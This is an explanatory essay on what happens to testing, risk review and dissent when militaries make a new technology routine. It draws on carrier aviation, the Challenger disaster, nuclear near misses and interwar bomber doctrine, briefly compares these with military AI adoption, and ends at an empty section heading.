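# What happens to safeguards when militaries make an experimental technology routine, from aviation to AI

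## What routine use means, and which safeguards are at stake

A military technology has reached routine use when it has stable funding, doctrine, trained users and a permanent owner, and the service has stopped treating it as a trial. Armed services usually try a new technology on a small scale first. Engineers build a few examples, selected crews use them, and commanders decide whether to buy more. Some technologies go no further, while others, such as radar, guided bombs and satellite navigation, become ordinary equipment that recruits learn to use.

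Making a technology routine matters for safety because people expect experiments to fail. They watch a trial closely, record what goes wrong and keep older equipment in reserve. Once the new equipment is standard, they may stop watching. Monitoring may also improve, since a permanent program can pay for test ranges, full-time safety staff and an accident reporting system, which a small prototype team seldom has. The outcome depends on three safeguards: testing, risk review and the hearing of dissent. The US military has been moving AI from trial projects into standard systems since 2017, and older technologies offer the longest record of how this change affects safeguards.

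### From prototype to program of record

The US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, pays for much of a technology's path from research to use. The American Interest's *All That DARPA Can Be* (2015) lists the steps it funds as research, development, prototyping, product design, demonstration, testing and implementation. The department is then also the first customer. Having one organization fund, judge and buy an invention is a good reason to want testers who don't answer to the developer.

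A prototype is a working version that engineers build to find out whether an idea is feasible. Many ideas never get past this stage. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which uses electromagnetic force instead of explosive to fire a projectile. The gun fired projectiles at hypersonic speed, but the heat wore out its barrels quickly and it needed more electricity than ships could spare (Herbert Lin, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, 2026). The Navy cancelled it in 2021.

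A demonstration shows a prototype to people who might fund or use it, generally under conditions its builders chose. Fielding means issuing the equipment to ordinary units. In US usage, a program of record has its own line in the multi-year defence budget and an office responsible for it. Doctrine is the official guidance on how a force fights. Once doctrine assumes that a unit has certain equipment, the service has to train people on it, stock spare parts and replace it when it wears out.

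The satellite navigation system GPS became fully routine. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticized the proposal because its future users had not formally established that they needed it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, soldiers carried GPS receivers that weighed eight kilograms and were hard to use. Nearly every US military vehicle, ship and aircraft now relies on GPS, and Lin notes that the military now worries that it depends on the system too much.

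Services don't always follow these steps in order. In Vietnam, soldiers were losing convoys to ambushes, so they armoured their own trucks with scavenged metal and mounted machine guns on them. Troops in Iraq did much the same, and the Army formally adopted the practice there only after 2005. Nina Kollars, whose research on these gun trucks is cited in *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017), found that improvisers can solve their immediate problem without making any permanent change. Some generals now want early fielding as a deliberate policy. James Rainey, as head of the US Army's Futures Command, argued for giving units small quantities of "good enough" equipment immediately and working with them to improve it.

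Testing equipment after fielding it is attractive when the equipment is cheap and changes fast, but it makes faults harder to act on. If testers report a fault before the service buys the equipment, the service can decline to buy it. Once the equipment is fielded, soldiers depend on it, and a commander who withdraws it has to give them something else.

### Testing, risk review and dissent

Developmental testing, which the developer runs or commissions, checks whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system in realistic conditions, against an opponent who does not cooperate, to see whether it would work in war.

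A sensor designed to detect people approaching a base illustrates the difference. Engineers trained it on the way humans walk and move, and a developmental test would check that it recognizes people walking towards it. But a squad of marines who tried to get past it undetected succeeded. In Lin's account, they hid under cardboard boxes, held a small tree in front of themselves and somersaulted for more than 1,000 feet. The sensor may well have met its specification in full, because nobody had thought to include such tactics in it.

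Developmental tests are still useful because they come early, cost less, and let engineers change one thing at a time to find the cause of a fault. Operational tests are expensive, so testers run few of them. They also come late, so they reveal problems when a program already has contracts, a schedule and supporters in Congress. That timing is one reason Congress created an independent office for operational testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983.

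Risk review follows testing and deals with known hazards that remain. Engineers estimate how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. An official then decides whether to fix the fault, restrict the use of the system or go ahead anyway. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named official to go ahead despite a known hazard. A waiver is official permission to skip a requirement, such as a test. Unlike an official who accepts a known risk, one who waives a test may never learn what hazards it would have found.

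The US Defense Department's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates hazards by severity and probability, and the department requires more senior officials to decide whether to accept the most serious risks. The principle is sound, but it depends on the probability estimate, which for a new technology is often little better than a guess. A program office that guesses low can keep the decision at its own level.

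Accepting a risk need not be reckless. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, proposes that squadrons first use AI tools where little can go wrong. For example, nobody should try out a new fuel-planning tool on a flight across an ocean. He also wants the Air Force to handle AI mishaps through its existing safety reporting and investigation system. The optimistic case for routine use is that a mature service already has procedures it can apply to a new technology.

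Hearing dissent matters when an engineer, a tester or a soldier believes that the official judgement is wrong. It requires a route to someone with the power to decide, an obligation on that person to answer, and some protection for the career of whoever spoke up. Formal channels are easier to create than a culture in which people use them. Lin describes a "can-do" ethos in the US military, a determination to complete the mission whatever the obstacles, which helps soldiers in combat but hinders them when they have to judge an unproven machine. His best example is the Future Combat System, an Army plan of the early 2000s to link vehicles, drones and sensors into one network. The Army spent at least $19 billion on the program before cancelling it. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, found a belief among its managers that they had to stay positive to motivate people and should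 not dwell on problems.

### What historians of military innovation have asked

Most scholars of how armed services adopt new technology have instead asked why some services change and others don't. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that services left to themselves tend to stay as they are, and that civilian leaders push them to innovate when foreign threats grow, helped by "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with civilians.

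Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that the decisive struggle takes place inside the service. Senior officers develop what he called a new theory of victory, an account of how the next war will be won and what it will require. They make it last by opening a path to promotion for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. Small Wars Journal calls this a bottom-up account, although senior officers lead much of the change.

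Adam Grissom reviewed the field in 2006 and sorted it into four schools, which traced innovation to relations between civilians and soldiers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, or culture. He thought all four looked mainly at change from the top. He also noticed that, in practice, his colleagues counted a change as an innovation only if it made a force more effective. This excludes the cases in which better testing might have helped. Rosen had looked for clear cases of harmful innovation in the US military and reported finding none.

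Later scholars have loosened the definition. Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, whose work is summarized in The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022), define military innovation as change meant to increase military power, so an innovation can fail and still count as one. Kendrick Kuo asks in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, when innovation does harm. He argues that a service with growing commitments and a shrinking budget is tempted to gamble on a radically new capability and to strip its older ones to pay for it. His main example is the British army, which between the wars built armoured brigades made up almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. They did badly against the Germans in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. Posen had warned against assuming that innovation is better than stability, according to War Room, the US Army War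 College's online journal, in July 2026.

None of these scholars set out to study safeguards, so their work offers only indirect evidence. Rosen, for example, described promotion paths as the means by which a new way of fighting survives its founders. But an officer whose career depends on a technology has a reason to defend it, and once such officers run the promotion boards, a junior critic has a reason to keep quiet. The promotion paths that make an innovation permanent may therefore also make it riskier to object to. Rosen did not test this, but one can do so using the histories of particular weapons.

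### Four ideas from sociology

Sociologists who study accidents have dealt with safeguards more directly. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but after a flight in 1981 engineers found that it had. They analysed the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable, and flights continued. The next flights came back safely, some with more damage, and each time the engineers judged the new damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which repeated success makes people treat a known warning sign as acceptable. She also found that the engineers had mostly followed the rules,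 with the reviews held and the paperwork in order.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected that cold weather would stiffen the seals. Managers pressed for data the engineers did not have, and the company's own management overruled them. By then, people who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it had once been up to those who wanted to fly to prove that it was safe.

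The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weak evidence that the next would be safe. If each flight has the same independent probability *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting (1 − *p*)^24 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.12. So 24 safe flights could not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a disaster rate of one in every eight or nine flights. The evidence was even weaker than this suggests, because the calculation assumes that all flights are alike, and no earlier launch had been as cold as Challenger's last.

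Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance is easy to overuse. Some warning signs do turn out to be harmless, and an organization that relaxes a rule after careful study has learned something. From outside, and before any accident, learning and normalization can look the same. The best way to tell them apart is to ask whether people changed their minds because of new tests of the mechanism or only because of a longer run of luck, which is a poor reason to relax a rule.

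Scott Snook, a US Army officer, examined a different kind of slippage in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard, in clear weather and with an American radar aircraft controlling the airspace. Written orders required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered. The helicopter crews had long been flying in before the sweep to do their own work, without harm, but the fighter pilots still expected to find no friendly aircraft there.

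Snook called the mechanism practical drift, the slow departure of everyday practice from written procedure. Headquarters writes rules for dangerous days when all units must act together. Most days don't require this, so each unit makes sensible changes to the rules to suit its own task, while assuming that the other units still follow them as written. These differences cause no harm until the units suddenly depend on each other. Vaughan's engineers knew about the damaged seals and persuaded themselves to accept them, but in Snook's case hardly anyone could see the whole problem, so a review of any one unit would probably have missed it.

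In his research on the accuracy of nuclear missiles, Donald MacKenzie found that confidence did not simply rise as people got closer to the technology. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew what those figures left out. Committed users and program managers, who had not produced the figures, doubted them least. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons doubted them a great deal. Barry Goldwater, a 1964 presidential candidate who favoured crewed bombers, made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) presents a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, with users in a dip. The graph is a schematic of a pattern that several studies suggest, not a measured curve. Its horizontal axis also combines distance from the technology with support for a rival weapon, since Goldwater was both far from the laboratory and in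 favour of bombers.

Still, if the pattern is roughly right, the people who doubt a technology least will make up a growing share of those who deal with it as its use becomes routine, because adoption adds users far faster than it adds engineers.

Lin's research on optimism helps explain why the engineers' doubts may not be passed on. People underestimate how long a new project will take even when they know that similar ones ran late, and they demand stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. Program managers also compete for money, and a manager who is frank about problems may lose the program before it has had a chance to work. Lin points out that outsiders can't tell whether a manager's optimism is sincere, and that it hardly matters, because the effect on the institution may be the same. He recommends independent technical reviews and decision points at which a program stops unless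 it has reached a stated level of maturity. Lin does not want to abolish optimism, without which nobody would have persisted with GPS, and the sceptics of 1977 are a reminder that doubters aren't always right.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) sets out an older dispute over whether an organization can keep all this under control. High-reliability theorists, some of whom drew on research with aircraft-carrier crews, hold that organizations can run dangerous technology safely for long periods, provided their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly, let people on the spot act and learn from errors. Charles Perrow, by contrast, argued in his normal-accident theory that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and in which one failure quickly causes the next. He added that extra safety devices introduce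 more parts that can interact.

Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, so he looked at near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive out to stop them. The alarm, a safety device, had created the danger, much as Perrow would expect.

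Sagan concluded that the record fitted normal-accident theory better, partly because dissent is risky for officers. Those who report a near miss invite blame, so they have an interest in calling it a success or not reporting it, and their organization learns less than high-reliability theory requires. The high-reliability side can reasonably reply that the safeguards did stop the fighters. The two sides disagree about how much of a good record is due to good practice and how much to luck, and the record alone can't settle that.

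### Three questions, and the trouble with the evidence

Three questions make it possible to compare a torpedo with a targeting algorithm.

How well testing works as a safeguard depends on whether the testers work for the developer, whether they use the equipment as soldiers will, and whether anyone plays the enemy. It also depends on whether testing continues after adoption, because both the equipment and its uses change.

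One safeguard is a rule about who may accept a risk and what evidence must be on record. Approval is a stronger safeguard when the official had the test results and could have refused. A written record also lets a later investigator see whether people relaxed a rule because of new evidence or because nothing had gone wrong yet.

We can judge how a military treats people who object by whether somebody with authority replied to them, whether anyone ran the test they asked for, and where they were working two years later. We can learn very little from the existence of a complaints procedure.

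The answers need careful handling because scholars have not picked their cases at random. Vaughan and Snook each began with a disaster and worked backwards. Nobody writes books about units that drifted from their procedures for years without an accident, so there is no way to say how often drift ends badly. Historians of innovation, by contrast, have mostly picked successes. According to *All the Ships that Never Sank*, a 2020 conference paper, severe selection bias undermines the whole literature on military innovation. Comparing the two groups of cases gives a fuller picture of the mechanisms, but the combined sample is still biased and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

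War makes it even harder to separate causes. When fighting starts, a service gets more money and new recruits, has less time, and comes under attack, often within months. If testing then becomes sloppier, routine adoption may have contributed little. Combat also reveals faults that peacetime trials missed, so a weapon's record can look worse just when its users are learning fastest.

The literature is also largely American and British. Jon Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) opens by comparing the British and German air forces in 1940, but its other three cases deal almost entirely with the American military, as a review in the Texas National Security Review points out. One reason, according to Griffin, is that much recent research has depended on access granted by mostly Western armed forces, which wanted to learn from Iraq and Afghanistan and may not keep granting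 it. Scholars know far less about how the Soviet, Russian or Chinese services treated their testers and dissenters. A pattern that recurs across American weapons may therefore reflect American institutions as much as military technology.

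## Carrier aviation in the US Navy, 1922 to the present

The US Navy kept experimenting with aircraft carriers for nearly twenty years after it put the first one into service, and it took much longer to make flying from them safe. Most of its system for preventing accidents dates from the 1950s and early 1960s, after years of treating heavy losses as normal.

The Navy's first carrier, USS Langley, joined the fleet in 1922. It was a converted coal ship with a top speed of about 15 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* calls it essentially an experimental platform. At first, commanders used it cautiously, mostly for defence. Nobody yet knew how many planes such a ship could handle, or what they could do to an enemy fleet.

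### War games, trials and fleet exercises

Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played war games using estimates from the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics of what aircraft would soon be able to do. In the early 1920s, these games suggested that a carrier's planes could deliver a powerful "pulse" of attack, according to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011). The games could not show whether a real crew could launch and recover enough planes to deliver one.

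Captain Joseph Reeves set out to learn what carrier aircraft could do aboard Langley. He came to the job from the War College in 1925. He was not a pilot but had qualified through a short observers' course, which the Navy had set up because the law required aviation commanders to have some flight training. Naval Gazing (2025), a naval history blog, recounts that he first told his aviators that they had no coordinated tactics and did not understand what their aircraft could do. He then gave them a long list of questions, which became known as "A Thousand and One Questions". One asked for the most efficient way to launch planes, and another for the widest gap to leave between planes searching for an enemy. Reeves admitted that he didn't know the answers. His crews wrote the answers they found into what became the textbook of naval aviation, according to another blog, Aviation Trivia (2015).

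The most important answer concerned landing. A plane coming aboard caught its tail hook on wires stretched across the deck. If the crew had to clear the deck before the next landing, the other planes circled and burned fuel. Reeves's crew instead pushed each plane forward to a parking area near the bow and raised a wire barrier behind it, so that the next pilot could land at once. Naval Gazing reports that the barrier cut the time per landing from three and a half minutes to 90 seconds or less, and Aviation Trivia reports that Reeves raised the number of aircraft aboard from eight to fourteen. At these rates, fourteen planes could land in 21 minutes or less, whereas eight had previously needed 28.

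Some of the longer-serving aviators thought all this was dangerous. Reeves overruled them, and on one day his crews launched and landed 127 aircraft, a record according to Sea History (2022). The Navy's historians say his fast-paced operations had an excellent safety record. Still, the doubters had reason to worry. A pilot who missed the wires on an empty deck could fly on and try again, but now a barrier and parked planes stood in the way. The arrangement was tolerable as long as aircraft were light and slow.

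The third step was the Fleet Problem, an annual exercise in which much of the Navy divided into two sides and fought a mock campaign. MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games* notes that Langley first took part in 1925, in the fifth exercise, giving the fleet a real carrier. Two much larger carriers, Lexington and Saratoga, joined for the ninth, in January 1929. Reeves, by then an admiral, was on the side attacking the Panama Canal. He proposed to take Saratoga on a long detour towards the Galapagos with a single cruiser as escort, partly because the Navy could not afford the fuel to send all the destroyers. Saratoga launched 70 planes before dawn from about 140 miles away. They surprised the defenders, and umpires ruled that they had destroyed two sets of locks.

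The exercise was also hard on the carriers. Battleships caught Lexington at close range, and the umpires should have counted it as sunk, but they ruled it only damaged so that it could stay in the exercise. After launching its planes, Saratoga ran into enemy battleships in fog and was "sunk", and a submarine then "sank" it again. One of the defenders' cruisers was ordered to change sides but broke the rules by still reporting to its old commander. So the umpires' score was a poor guide to who would have won a real battle. The critique afterwards was more useful, because the senior officers had seen both the power and the weakness of the new weapon and could argue from the same evidence. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried about the risks the carriers had run. Admiral William Pratt, who had approved the plan, thought that destroying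 the canal was worth the loss of a carrier.

The Navy also changed its mind about what to buy. In 1931 torpedo planes looked so limited that it approved a carrier, Ranger, too small to carry them. Later Fleet Problems suggested that torpedo planes working with bombers and fighters could threaten even the largest ships, and engines were improving, so in 1934 the Bureau of Aeronautics asked manufacturers for a better torpedo plane. The resulting aircraft could fly 700 miles with a thousand-pound torpedo, and its successor, designed in 1939, could fly 1,200 miles with 1,600 pounds. Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that gaming at the War College made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the fleet that won in the Pacific. That is hard to prove, since the United States also built far more carriers than Japan, but the games did give the fleet questions to test at sea.

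In *Learning to Fly*, Lewis (2026) attributes the Navy's success with carriers to the way it spread learning among pilots, deck crews, engineers and commanders. The US Army left learning to a small group of advocates. In 1918 Britain gave nearly all its military aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, whose leaders cared more about bombing cities and factories than about the fleet. Lewis, a retired vice admiral, takes this history as a warning against running innovation from the centre. The argument is suggestive at best, because it compares only three services and they differed in many other ways. Spreading learning also did little to standardize how people flew, which later did the Navy serious harm.

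In 1937 Captain Sidney Kraus of the Bureau of Aeronautics warned that future aircraft would be heavier and would need to land with their engines running. The rules then required pilots to cut the engine just before touching the wires, at about 65 miles an hour. A heavy plane under power could bounce over the wires, clear the barrier and crash into the parked aircraft. Kraus recommended landing trials with existing twin-engined planes. His warning went largely unheeded, and Hone and colleagues found no evidence that senior officers understood how much his memorandum would change carrier operations.

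### Jets arrive

Carrier aviation became routine during the Second World War. The Navy and Marine Corps had 1,774 combat aircraft in 1941 and 29,125 in 1945, and the number of Navy pilots rose from about 4,100 to nearly 50,000. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H Gram 075* gives a figure of 8,184 Navy deaths in wartime aviation accidents, not including those killed in action.

Wartime success also weakened the arrangements that had produced it. Responsibility for solving tactical problems moved from the War College to the fleet's own staffs, and the College did not get it back. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that had questioned experts in secret hearings about the purpose of each new ship design, lost its standing. The Bureau of Aeronautics lost most of its say in policy and concentrated on buying faster aircraft. Hone and colleagues count all three among the four institutions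 that earlier innovation in naval aviation had depended on. As the Navy began to buy jets, it therefore had fewer institutions that could examine how faster planes would land on carriers.

The Navy bought jets in a hurry. The Soviet Union was developing its own, and leaders of the new US Air Force argued that long-range bombers with atomic weapons had made carriers irrelevant. Rubel (2010), in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*, describes how the Navy hedged by ordering designs from several companies, hoping that at least one would work. It also ordered some models in quantity before test pilots had finished evaluating them, and squadrons had to discover many of the faults themselves. Between 1945 and 1959, 22 Navy fighters made their first flights, compared with five in the following 46 years. Some of the designs were useful, but others were disappointing and the Navy soon retired them.

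Jets burned fuel quickly, so a landing delay that was a nuisance for a propeller plane could be fatal. In 1950, off Korea, a carrier staff planned to move 64 Panther jets from a departing carrier to its replacement. The weather closed the airfields ashore and the decks were pitching. The jets ran short of fuel and had to land anyway, and many broke up. Gerald Miller, a staff officer who later became a vice admiral, remembered the admiral putting his head in his hands and shaking. Miller blamed the small ships, the new planes and the straight deck, which still depended on Reeves's barrier.

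In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew. Rubel writes that the accident rate was well above 50 per 100,000 flight hours, and higher still for fighters and attack planes on carriers. At a rate of 50, a pilot flying 200 hours a year could expect an accident about every ten years. The figures cover helicopters, trainers and patrol planes as well as jets.

The losses caused less alarm than one might expect because naval aviators had never known anything much better. Rubel notes that the accident rate before the Second World War had been hardly lower. Pilots saw themselves as daredevils. One who trained in 1943 recalled little emphasis on safety beyond whatever advice his instructors chose to pass on. In one squadron that flew at night in the early 1950s, crashes were so frequent that nobody expected all the aircraft in a departing detachment to come back. These squadrons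 had inherited a high death rate as part of the job, unlike the shuttle engineers Diane Vaughan studied, who analysed each sign of damage and gradually talked themselves into accepting it.

### Which reforms worked?

After the Second World War, British engineers and aviators developed three devices that the US Navy soon adopted. A steam catapult could launch heavier planes. A mirror with lights showed a pilot whether he was descending at the right angle. An angled deck pointed the landing strip away from the parked aircraft, so a pilot who missed the wires could open the throttle and go round again. The angled deck removed the danger that Kraus had described in 1937. The official chronology *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995* calls the catapult and angled deck together the greatest advance in carrier capability since the Second World War. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy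 tries to stem air crash rate* reported general agreement in 1980 that the three inventions had made carrier flying safer.

People and procedures changed more slowly. The Navy's first flight-safety agency had 25 staff, while the Air Force's had 525. In 1953 James Flatley, a captain and war hero, wrote a severe report on naval aviation safety, and his reputation probably made it harder to dismiss. Over the following years, the Navy trained safety officers for its squadrons, improved its accident investigations, and published a magazine that told aviators about others' crashes and near misses. The agency grew into the Naval Safety Center, whose database supplied Rubel's accident figures. New pilots began to go through replacement training squadrons, which taught them to fly the aircraft they would use in the fleet and also checked how fleet crews were flying.

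In 1961 the Navy introduced a program of standard procedures called NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization). Until then, pilots had picked up much of their technique from one another, and some resented being told to do everything in "the one best way". They feared it would make them worse at thinking for themselves in an emergency or in combat. This was a serious objection, because the Navy owed part of its victory at Midway to a decision that the leader of a strike group made in the air. Rubel thinks pilots also resisted because standard procedures made worthless some of the skills by which they had recognized a good aviator, and they minded losing those skills more than learning new ones. They were also reluctant to copy anything from the Air Force.

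In 2010 Rubel put the usual rate at one accident or fewer per 100,000 flight hours, about a fiftieth of the 1954 rate. The same imaginary pilot would now have to fly for 500 years to expect one. The number of aircraft lost fell even more steeply. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost seven aircraft in 2015, compared with the 776 lost in 1954, but this exaggerates the improvement because naval aviation was much larger in the 1950s. The accident rate is a better guide, though it is also inexact because the definition of a serious accident has changed over the years.

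Nobody can be sure how much of this each reform achieved, because the Navy introduced them close together and never tried them separately. The angled deck deserves much of the credit for preventing one kind of crash on carriers, but it could not have helped the many aircraft among the 776 that were nowhere near a carrier. Most accidents involved some error by the crew, which suggests that training and standard procedures mattered a great deal across the whole force. Designers also added ejection seats, backup hydraulic systems and controls that steadied a jet in flight, which made later aircraft more forgiving of pilots' mistakes.

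The timing is another reason not to give NATOPS too much credit. Naval aviation did not match the Air Force's accident rate until 1988, 27 years after the procedures arrived, and by then a more reliable fighter, the F/A-18 Hornet, had reached the fleet in numbers. Vought built 1,261 of an older fighter, the F-8 Crusader, and 1,106 of them were in accidents. Rubel writes as though all of these aircraft were wrecked, which they may not have been, but a better manual probably would not have made the Crusader safe. The comparison with the Air Force is also not quite fair, because its pilots land on long, stationary runways. From 1949 to 1988 the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew, mostly to accidents. Routine use took decades to bring the money, staff and records needed to reduce the losses.

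### How carrier crews avoid accidents

By the 1980s carriers looked so reliable that scholars came to study them. Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine pilot, persuaded the Navy to let him aboard with the physicist Gene Rochlin and the psychologist Karlene Roberts. They followed two ships, Carl Vinson and Enterprise, through training and into the Pacific. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) became a founding work of high-reliability theory, which Scott Sagan later tested against Charles Perrow's idea of normal accidents.

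On paper, the ship was run by orders from the top, but during flight operations people of different ranks argued, negotiated and checked one another's work. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Officers might review and even criticize the decision, but they would not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. This is about as strong a protection for dissent as any military organization offers.

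The crews also relied on repeated checks. The machinery that brakes a landing plane has to be set for the plane's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear out the tail hook, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Four engines controlled the wires, and separate teams set each by hand while as many as a dozen people listened in. Enterprise made its 250,000th landing in April 1987, after roughly a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. A million settings without a loss would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a loss rate above about three per million settings, by the same calculation that showed 24 safe shuttle flights to be weak evidence. In both cases, the calculation assumes that every trial is alike. The record also left out wrong settings that somebody caught in time, which would have shown how often the crew needed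 its backups.

Rochlin and colleagues described NATOPS and similar written guidance as a "book of historical errors", which told crews what had ended badly before but gave little help in making the whole ship run well. People learned that from each other. Almost the entire crew changed every forty months, so nearly everyone aboard was teaching somebody, and long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. The researchers argued that this turnover, which might be expected to make a dangerous workplace worse, helped keep carriers safe because newcomers questioned old habits and kept the crew from settling into a complacent routine.

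The practice was easy to damage. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one ship's preparation, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and Rochlin and colleagues saw the risks to people and equipment rise. The officers went ahead anyway. The researchers wrote that people in a service that prides itself on being able to do anything are reluctant to admit they are not ready until matters are already bad. Although a sailor could stop a landing because of a loose tool on the deck, nobody had similar power to stop a deployment because of a shortened schedule.

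Critics have questioned how widely the findings apply. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research looked at parts of larger organizations, and that flight operations are only one of a carrier's many complicated jobs. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both high-reliability theory and normal-accident theory. The carrier article itself also gives reasons for caution. The researchers chose organizations that already had good records, spent time on only a few ships, and were guests of the Navy. They called their conclusions preliminary. They studied peacetime operations and expected commanders to accept more risk in war. Their account is good evidence that carrier crews worked this way in the 1980s, but much weaker evidence that these habits produced the fall in accidents, because most of that fall happened before the researchers arrived.

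### Known hazards in established aircraft

Recent figures suggest that the long improvement has stopped, though it is less clear that flying has become more dangerous. According to Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise*, the number of Class A flight mishaps, the most serious category, more than doubled between the 2019 and 2021 financial years, to 12. The rate in 2021 was nevertheless close to its ten-year average. Damage of $2.5 million is enough to make an accident Class A, so more accidents qualify as parts become more expensive. There are also so few accidents a year that one or two more or fewer can create or erase an apparent trend.

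The V-22 Osprey shows that an established aircraft can keep flying with hazards its owners know about. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps first sent it to war in 2007, and the Navy now uses a version to carry supplies to carriers. Four crashes in 2022 and 2023 killed 20 people. In December 2025 the Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the Navy's aircraft, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, each published a review finding that the program had left serious safety risks unresolved for years.

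One of these risks was that a clutch in the system that drives the rotors could slip and then suddenly grip again, sending a shock through the machinery. The Marine Corps had known about the problem since 2010, and in June 2022 it brought down an Osprey in California, killing five marines. The services had a formal process for recording and rating the hazard, but no set point at which they had to fix the fault or stop flying. Such decisions get harder once squadrons depend on an aircraft and have nothing to replace it. If a risk acceptance expired after a fixed period unless a senior official signed it again with new evidence, somebody would at least have to reconsider the risk.

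### The comparison with AI

People who want the US military to adopt AI faster often cite carriers. Daniels is more cautious in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* (2023). He thinks the interwar Navy learned quickly because it worked on a specific problem, a war with Japan across the Pacific, and tested its ideas in realistic exercises. He wants the Pentagon to test AI just as concretely with China in mind, and warns against war games designed on the assumption that the software will perform consistently. He also credits William Moffett, the admiral who led the Bureau of Aeronautics, with bringing aviators into the officer corps and giving them a path to command carriers and fleets.

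Daniels sees several limits to the comparison. A carrier is large, visible and belongs to one service, whereas AI is a collection of methods for tasks as different as steering a drone and sorting documents. A tool that works in one setting may fail in another, so a successful trial proves less than Langley's did. When he wrote, the Pentagon's lead AI office set policy, while the services would build most of the tools. Private companies develop the underlying technology, and the armed forces follow.

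Daniels draws his lessons from the 1920s and 1930s, when the Navy was discovering what carriers could do. The jet age is at least as relevant to safety, and it points to a difficulty he does not discuss, which is that AI failures may be harder to count than crashes. Jet crashes were obvious, so the Navy could count its wrecks and dead even in the years when it did little about them. A mistaken recommendation from software may leave no visible damage, particularly if the person who followed it never learns that it was wrong. A military that wants records like the Naval Safety Center's for AI will first have to decide what counts as an accident.

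## Unescorted daylight bombing in the US Army Air Corps, 1926 to 1944

While the US Navy tested carriers in its yearly exercises, the Army's airmen developed their theory of bombing mostly in a classroom. They concluded that heavy bombers could fly deep into enemy country by day, without fighter escort, and destroy chosen factories. They began applying the theory against Germany in 1942, but heavy losses in October 1943 forced them to stop sending bombers that far without escort.

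### Mitchell and his followers

Brigadier General Billy Mitchell did more than any other American to spread the idea that bombers could decide a war. He commanded 1,481 Allied aircraft at the battle of Saint-Mihiel in France in September 1918 and later campaigned for an air force independent of the Army. After a Navy airship broke up in a storm in September 1925, he publicly accused the War and Navy Departments of incompetence and criminal negligence. A court-martial convicted him of insubordination that December, and he resigned early in 1926. Lewis treats the trial as the climax of a period in which the Army sidelined dissenters instead of learning from exercises and demonstrations. The Army could reply that it punished Mitchell for insulting his superiors, not for his views on bombing.

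Others with similar views gathered at the Air Corps Tactical School, the most senior school in Army aviation, which moved from Virginia to Maxwell Field in Alabama in 1931. It officially existed to teach officers how to use aircraft in war. Aviation had no long-established doctrine to teach, so the instructors developed one (Finney, 1955, *History of the Air Corps Tactical School, 1920-1940*). A small circle at the school, which included many future generals, later became known as the "bomber mafia" (*The Tactical School*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). By the early 1930s, these once-dissenting views were close to orthodoxy in the Army's air arm.

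The Army's General Staff still disagreed, wanting aircraft mainly to support troops and defend the coast. When the school's commandant suggested in 1938 that the Air Corps accepted the school's textbooks as guiding doctrine, the Army's adjutant general reminded him that they had no official standing. Airmen who wanted money for long-range bombers therefore presented them as defensive weapons. This kept the program going, but the Army was buying the bomber for defense while the airmen planned to use it for another purpose. Nobody outside the Air Corps had much reason to check whether it could serve that purpose.

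### Why bombers were supposed to manage alone

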